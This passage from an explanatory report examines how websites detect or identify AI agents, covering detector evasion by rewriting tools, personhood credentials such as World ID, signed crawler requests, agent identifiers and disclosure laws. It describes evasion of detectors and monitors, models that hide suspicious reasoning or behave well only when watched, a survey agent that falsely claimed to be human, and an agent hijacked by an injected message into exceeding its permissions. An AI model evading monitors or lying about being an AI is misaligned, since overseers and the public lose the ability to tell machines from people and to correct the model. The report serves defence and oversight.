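A detector's maker might keep secret which features it measures, because an operator can't easily train against undisclosed ones. But each verdict reveals a little about those features. Substack, a publishing platform, lets readers run Pangram on posts published since 21 July, according to Financial Express, and an operator could use the same tool to check an agent's posts. Secrecy also didn't protect against Pedrotti and colleagues' method, which used only human articles and the model's own. And a resident who loses an account because of a secret test has little chance of showing that the test was wrong.

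Developers can apply the same idea to their own models by keeping some monitors out of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model to remove suspicious thoughts from its reasoning may only teach it to avoid detection. Developers can use the held-out monitors to check whether the thoughts are gone or just harder to see.

Using several kinds of evidence makes evasion harder because a change that evades one detector may be caught by another. When Rivera Soto and colleagues ran AI comments through a program that imitates a person's style, StyleDetect's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.87, but that of Binoculars, which measures word probability, rose from 0.79 to 0.92. The program left new traces, as the browsers' stealth modes did. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also found that light rewriting by a small model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect.

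*Triospect* (2026) combines three kinds of statistical signal and did much better than a standard detector against commercial "humanisers", services that rewrite AI text to sound human. *IdeaLens* (2026) looks for signs of AI in a text's ideas instead of its wording. Across seven sets of disguised texts, its detection rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for a version of EditLens. Pangram 4's fell by 4.9, so detectors can also resist disguise in other ways. These results don't show how well the successful detectors would work against models trained specifically to evade them.

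Each extra signal can also add false alarms, as Nakajima and Mizuno found when they acted on a flag from any one of their 23 classifiers. Requiring several detectors to agree would avoid most of those false alarms but let more agents through.

### Watching for longer and making deception expensive

The best evidence that detection can recover comes from pooling many texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues could identify the models trained against Fast-DetectGPT once they had five comments. Their own rewriting system, which had escaped every detector on single comments, stayed hard to detect on Reddit even with up to about 50 of them. On blogs, which it hadn't trained on, five texts were enough to detect it.

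An account that posts every evening would reach 50 posts in seven weeks. The residents' forum keeps its members' histories, so the moderator would eventually have enough posts unless the operator kept changing accounts. By then, the posts might already have influenced the vote on the car park.

Long observation also helps reveal hidden goals, because an agent that hides one has to conceal it every time. Whether it reveals the goal depends on what it believes about monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that behaves well only because it expects somebody to check. Such a model might misbehave where privacy rules suggest that nobody keeps records, which is also where investigators have the least to examine.

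A test can also remain useful after training if passing it costs more than an operator will pay. Rivera Soto and colleagues' system took 5.64 seconds to rewrite each text, about ten times as long as a model trained against one detector needed to write a text. They suggest this would make large-scale use more expensive. But rewriting 50 posts for a single fake neighbour would take less than five minutes of computing. As with CAPTCHAs, cost is a better defence against spam than against an operator patiently running a few accounts.

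### People who write more like chatbots

Training makes AI writing more like human writing, and human writing may also be becoming more like AI writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words favoured by AI have become significantly more common in news text, while comparable ordinary words have not. AI may have written some of that news, so the finding doesn't prove that journalists' own habits have changed.

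Speech is better evidence than writing because people seldom read a chatbot's words aloud in casual conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most of the AI-associated words it tracked became moderately more common in unscripted spoken English after 2022. Many were already becoming more common before then, and the researchers say they can't definitively attribute the change to AI.

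In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations and found that users adapted to ChatGPT's style about as much as people adapt to one another, while ChatGPT adapted to its users far more. Still, people who talk to chatbots every day have many chances to pick up their phrasing, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research showing that people who write with AI models end up with more similar styles. When either side's style moves toward the other's, the total variation distance between human and AI text shrinks, and that distance limits how well any text detector can work.

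A small change in people's habits can greatly increase false positives. In the earlier example, a marker appeared in 60% of an agent's messages and 40% of a person's, and the moderator flagged anyone who used it in more than half of 100 messages. That rule flagged about 2% of people. If people's use rose to 45%, it would flag about 13%, raising the forum's false alarms from about 200 to roughly 1,300. Raising the threshold to more than 55 messages would bring the rate back to about 2%, but the moderator would miss about 18% of agents instead of 3%.

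Researchers have not measured how much this drift has already raised false positive rates, but detectors can wrongly flag people whose style resembles AI's. A detector tested in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) labelled 76.3% of human scientific abstracts as AI-written, apparently because it responded to formal prose. With a threshold strict enough to clear all the human abstracts, it caught only 1.2% of the AI text. This detector was far worse than the leading products, and *IdeaLens* wrongly flagged only 0.01% of 10,000 web pages from April 2019. However, those pages predate ChatGPT, so they don't reflect any drift since then.

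Tests of disguised text can also miss the problem. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) notes that most such tests alter the AI text and compare it with untouched human writing, although people routinely run their own drafts through grammar checkers and other tools. A fairer test would alter both. To measure the effect of drift, researchers would also need recent writing known to come from people, which they could get by watching volunteers write.

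## Can credentials and disclosure replace detection?

A site can ask visitors to prove what they are instead of trying to detect agents that operators may be hiding. This can work because most people are willing to show that they are human and many operators are willing to declare their agents. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. An agent identifier shows which agent is acting and for whom. Governments can also require operators to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

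### How a personhood credential works

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose credentials that rely on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. Their group included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

Suppose a resident wants a credential. She applies to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows her passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential, then sends one to her phone. She may be able to do all this online, because she had to appear in person to get the passport.

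When she joins the residents' forum, the site requires proof that she is a person. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof confirms that she holds a valid credential and hasn't used it on the forum before, but it doesn't reveal her name or the credential itself.

To recognise a credential it has met before, the forum needs a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit. In one common design, the phone holds a secret number *k* and calculates:

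pseudonym = *H*(*k*, name of the service)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string from which nobody can practically recover the input. The same input always gives the same string, so if she tries to open a second account, the forum gets the same pseudonym and can refuse her. A dating site would get a completely different pseudonym. The zero-knowledge proof shows that *k* belongs to one of the issuer's credentials without showing which one. The phone never reveals *k*, so the issuer can't calculate her pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues want this privacy to hold even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

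They also want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. A single issuer could shut somebody out of every site at once, and without a cap on credentials, one person could open any number of fake accounts. If the forum accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential, each person could open up to three accounts. A consultant who wanted ten fake neighbours would need at least four people's credentials.

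Bans would also work better. Today, an operator who loses an account can open another. With credentials, the moderator could block the pseudonym, and the operator would need somebody else's credential to return.

### Lending a credential to an agent

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not who is writing. The consultant could join the forum with her own credential and then leave an agent to post from the account. Adler and colleagues accept this and note that a dating site that banned agents would still have to look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. The forum would also need a detector to find out whether a machine was writing the posts.

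People could also sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and hand the accounts over to bots, much as paid workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots. They mainly propose limiting how often each credential works at each service. A person with one credential could then supply the forum with only one account, whereas a CAPTCHA worker can solve puzzles all day. Issuers can also set credentials to expire, or check from time to time that the original holder still has them.

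These limits should work well against a spammer who needs 100,000 accounts, but less well against an operator running five fake neighbours, who only has to persuade five people to lend a credential.

Credentials can also be stolen. Letting people easily cancel and replace a stolen credential makes theft less rewarding, but if replacement is too easy, one person can collect several credentials.

Limiting accounts would also make the forum detector's alarms less reliable. Suppose ten operators run the 100 agents among the forum's 10,000 accounts, and the new rule leaves each operator with one agent. Having far fewer agents would benefit the forum. But only about 5% of the original detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 32% before, so the moderator would have more trouble finding the remaining agents.

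### World ID in 2026

The best-known system of this kind is World ID. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind it. A sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises before World issues an ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). World turns the iris image into a code and compares it with a global database so that nobody can register twice (Thubron, *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users*).

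World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the number of people at about 17.9 million in April 2026. World has grown rapidly, but that total is less than 2% of its goal of a billion.

It is less clear how much people use the ID. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports 150 million uses, citing the company's product chief, Tiago Sada. TechIntelPro's *World ID scales proof of human across digital platforms in AI era* quotes Sada as saying more than 450 million.

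World offers three levels of World ID check, and each company chooses which to require. The lowest level of assurance is a selfie check, the middle is an official identity document and the highest is the Orb. Adler and colleagues list selfie checks among the methods that capable AI can defeat. A "verified" label on a profile therefore means little unless readers know which check the site used.

In October 2026, World made its ID available to Zoom's business customers, so that people on a video call can prove they aren't deepfakes. Torpey points out that several of the first financial firms to try it, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's WLD token. Their participation is therefore weak evidence that companies with no stake in the project want the ID.

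World's highest level of proof still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that Tools for Humanity has laid off staff and plans to shrink in most of its markets and concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Someone who lives elsewhere may be able to download the app but have no Orb within reach.

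Thubron lists bans, suspensions or serious orders from regulators in Kenya, Spain, Hong Kong, Portugal, Indonesia, Brazil and Bavaria, mostly over privacy. According to IAPP's *Sam Altman, Alex Blania discuss Tools for Humanity's biometric technology*, Altman replied to such concerns in 2025 by saying that people need time to get used to new technology. That reply doesn't address regulators' objections to how a company collects data.

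The company's technical replies are more relevant. It says it doesn't keep raw iris images unless the user consents. *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) reports that an April redesign added account recovery and one-time "nullifiers", markers that record the use of a credential and are meant to protect anonymity.

A personhood credential doesn't need an iris scan, so objections to the Orb don't apply to every such system. British Columbia's government already issues a similar credential, and Adler and colleagues suggest building others on driving licences and passports.

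### Who would go without one

Credentials based on official documents would exclude people without those documents. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people worldwide lack official identification, and they expect refugees to have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. They say that sites can make credentials optional and require them only for extra features, and that new issuers might reach people whom existing digital identity systems leave out.

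Optional credentials still affect people who don't have one, because readers may distrust what they write. Suppose 70% of the forum's 9,900 people get a credential and none of the 100 agents do. The accounts without one would belong to 2,970 people and 100 agents, so only about 3% would be agents. About 99% of people would need a credential before even half of the accounts without one belonged to agents.

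Surveillance is another drawback. Two sites can't link a person's pseudonyms, but they can still recognise her browser by its fingerprint, which Adler and colleagues concede their proposal doesn't prevent. They also warn that a dishonest site could trick users into uploading a passport photograph by claiming that their credential needs renewing, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Even where the privacy protections work, people who don't trust them may stop speaking freely.

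The strongest reply from supporters of personhood credentials is that, without them, sites that can no longer tell people from machines may demand legal names and identity documents, which reveal far more. This is a good argument for using credentials on a site that already asks for a passport, but it is less persuasive for the residents' forum, which people have been able to join with an email address.

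### When a crawler gives a false name

Asking agents to identify themselves is useful only if a site can check the answer, because anyone can copy the user-agent string that identifies a crawler.

On 28 August 2026, the security company GreyNoise reported that automated scanners at 824 internet addresses had forged the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. According to PPC Land, the scanners were looking for files that contain passwords and cloud access keys. They copied the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, character for character.

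GreyNoise compared the scanners' addresses with the lists that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon publish for their crawlers, and found no matches. In 263,849 sessions, scanners identified themselves as Google-Extended, which no real crawler does, because Google uses that name only as a setting that lets sites opt out of AI training.

Real crawlers also behaved differently from false ones. The genuine ClaudeBot requested robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may visit, more than any other path, and it never requested password files. Scanners using the six most closely studied false names never requested robots.txt. GreyNoise didn't identify who ran the scanners or find that any site had returned a file.

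Many sites don't even make the simple address check. PPC Land cites a test in which the security company DataDome visited 698,214 websites under the name of an AI assistant. Almost 80% neither blocked nor challenged the visitor.

Sites also need to update their address lists often. In August 2026, Apple added 4,656 addresses for its crawler at once. A site still using the old list was missing two-thirds of Apple's published addresses and could mistake the real crawler for an impostor.

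### Signing each request

A digital signature avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the address. An operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each request, its software signs details such as the site's name and the time with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key. A scanner can copy the operator's name, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

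Cloudflare proposed such a system, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025 and in October published a format for registries where sites can look up the keys. Google mentioned an experimental version in March 2026. PPC Land reports that few AI operators have adopted the system, so most sites still rely on address lists.

Cloudflare is also working on a system called PACT, which had not launched by 31 July 2026. Manic (2026) writes in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT makes sites decide separately whether a visitor is a person and whether to let an agent in.

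A valid Web Bot Auth signature identifies an organisation, but not necessarily a particular agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a company running thousands of agents could sign all their requests the same way. If one agent misbehaved, a site might have to block them all or find another way to tell them apart.

### An identity for each agent

Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose identifiers for individual agents. Each agent would carry a permanent, verifiable number, along with information about its operator, its model and what it is allowed to do. If it started other agents, their identifiers would show which agent had started them. A registry would record which identifiers were valid and cancel those of compromised agents.

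In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The agent presents an insurer with a signed token that lists the agent's number, the hospital's name, the employee who authorised it and its only permitted task, submitting claims. The insurer checks the token against the registry and lets the agent in.

While submitting a claim, the agent also asks for a patient's past insurance records. The insurer sees that this goes beyond the permitted task, blocks the agent, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital. The hospital checks its logs and finds that a malicious message had taken control of the agent. Without the identifier, the insurer might have seen only an unusual request from unknown software.

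This works because the agent connects directly to the insurer's software, which can require a token. But an agent would reach the residents' forum through an ordinary browser. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect identifiers to work much less well for agents that do this, since a site may be unable to tell them from people.

Attackers may also steal tokens or keep changing identities. Existing proposals are better at proving who operates an agent than at proving which tools it uses or what it may do. Several incompatible standards are competing, so a site may not be able to read every token. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require identifiers or pay organisations to adopt them, starting with healthcare and finance, where regulators already set security rules.

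A detailed identifier could also expose private information. A record of who authorised each agent, kept for later investigations, may reveal business relationships or conflict with privacy laws that limit how much data organisations keep. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs here too, which would let an agent prove it had permission for a payment without revealing who gave it.

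Criminals who run their own models have little reason to register their agents, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most such agents to remain unidentified. But an unsanctioned agent may belong to a law-abiding company. If the company's software adds the identifier after the model chooses an action, the agent can't simply leave it out. It could still reach a site through another service, as the agents seeking Chinese map data did with urlquery.net's remote browser. The map site would then receive that service's identity instead of the agent's.

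### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators can require disclosure from operators who would not volunteer it. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design their systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date. Operators must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. That duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a consultant who reviews and takes responsibility for every post may not have to tell readers that a model wrote the posts.

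California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or almost all, produced without a person. The law probably wouldn't cover an agent campaigning about a car park, because the council's decision is neither a sale nor an election. A later California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable user might think they were human.

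New York has gone further for minors. From 1 January 2027, it will bar companies from offering minors companion chatbots that suggest they are human, according to National Law Review's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law exempts customer service chatbots.

These laws are easiest to enforce against companies with a known product, because an inspector can open the app and check for a notice. To enforce a similar rule against an anonymous forum account, somebody would first have to show that an AI was running it, which again requires detection.

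### Asking the model

The simplest way to get disclosure is to ask an account whether it is an AI. When asked, Westwood's survey agent claimed to be human every time, while Tencent's Hy3 model readily said it was an AI but usually named another company's model. Neither case shows how often models in general tell the truth, but the difference suggests that the answer depends heavily on the agent's setup.

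An admission is useful even if many agents lie. If half the forum's 100 agents admitted what they were when asked and no person claimed to be a machine, the moderator would find 50 agents without a false alarm. The moderator would learn much less from a denial, because agents would still make up about 0.5% of the accounts that denied being machines, compared with 1% of all accounts. On a site like Moltbook, where people had reason to pose as machines, even an admission would be weak evidence.

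### What credentials can show about goals

Adler and colleagues say one use of personhood credentials is to expose agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. They imagine a marketplace where AI assistants buy and sell for their users. A fraudster's agent openly identifies as an AI but claims to represent a customer who doesn't exist. If the marketplace required each agent to have a personhood credential behind it, the fraudster would need one from a real person.

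Credentials could also show that several agents belong to the same person without naming that person. For example, a buyer might send five agents to make low offers so that a seller thinks an item is worth little. If the seller could see that all five had the same owner, the trick would be much less likely to work.

Companies are already building such links. World's AgentKit lets an agent act on behalf of a verified person, and Axios reports that Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to check that a person approved an agent's action. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) says the $52 million will help bring World ID to AI agents as well as people. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World's new banking tools also include agent verification.

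But the person behind an agent may not be the source of its goal. The consultant's credential would be equally valid whether her agent argued about the car park as instructed or took up cycle lanes unasked. It would still be useful, because the forum could hold her responsible in either case. If she ignored complaints, the moderator could block her pseudonym, which would shut out the agent without anyone having to work out its goal. Anyone who wanted to sue her would need more than the credential, because it doesn't reveal her name.

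An agent identifier with a list of permitted actions provides more direct evidence that an agent is unsanctioned. The hospital's agent was allowed to submit claims but not to ask for past records, so its request was clearly out of bounds. But the goal behind that request came from an attacker, not the agent. The test also depends on narrow permissions. If the consultant had authorised her agent to post on the forum, every message about cycle lanes would have been allowed.

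The agents on DseWiki were probably supposed to read the web but not write to it. If their requests had carried an identifier stating that restriction, and the old wiki had been able to read the identifier, the site could have refused the first edit without the moderator needing to know why the agent wanted to post.
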